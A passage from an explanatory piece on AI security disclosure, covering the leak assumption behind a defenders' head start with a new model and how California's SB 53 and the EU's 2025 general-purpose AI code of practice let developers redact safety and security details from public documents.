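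They also assume that no attacker gets the new model during the head start. A leak would remove the advantage, and leaks become more likely as the company includes more defenders. Swire's military case has the same requirement, since the developer must be able to identify friendly defenders to tell only them.

### What the law lets developers withhold

Recent rules for AI developers also distinguish what the public sees from what others may see. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires developers to publish safety documents. It lets them redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

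The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safety or security measures less effective, but the EU's AI Office receives much fuller versions. A published summary of a model report must still describe the company's protective measures in general terms, so the public may learn that a model has a defence without learning how it works.
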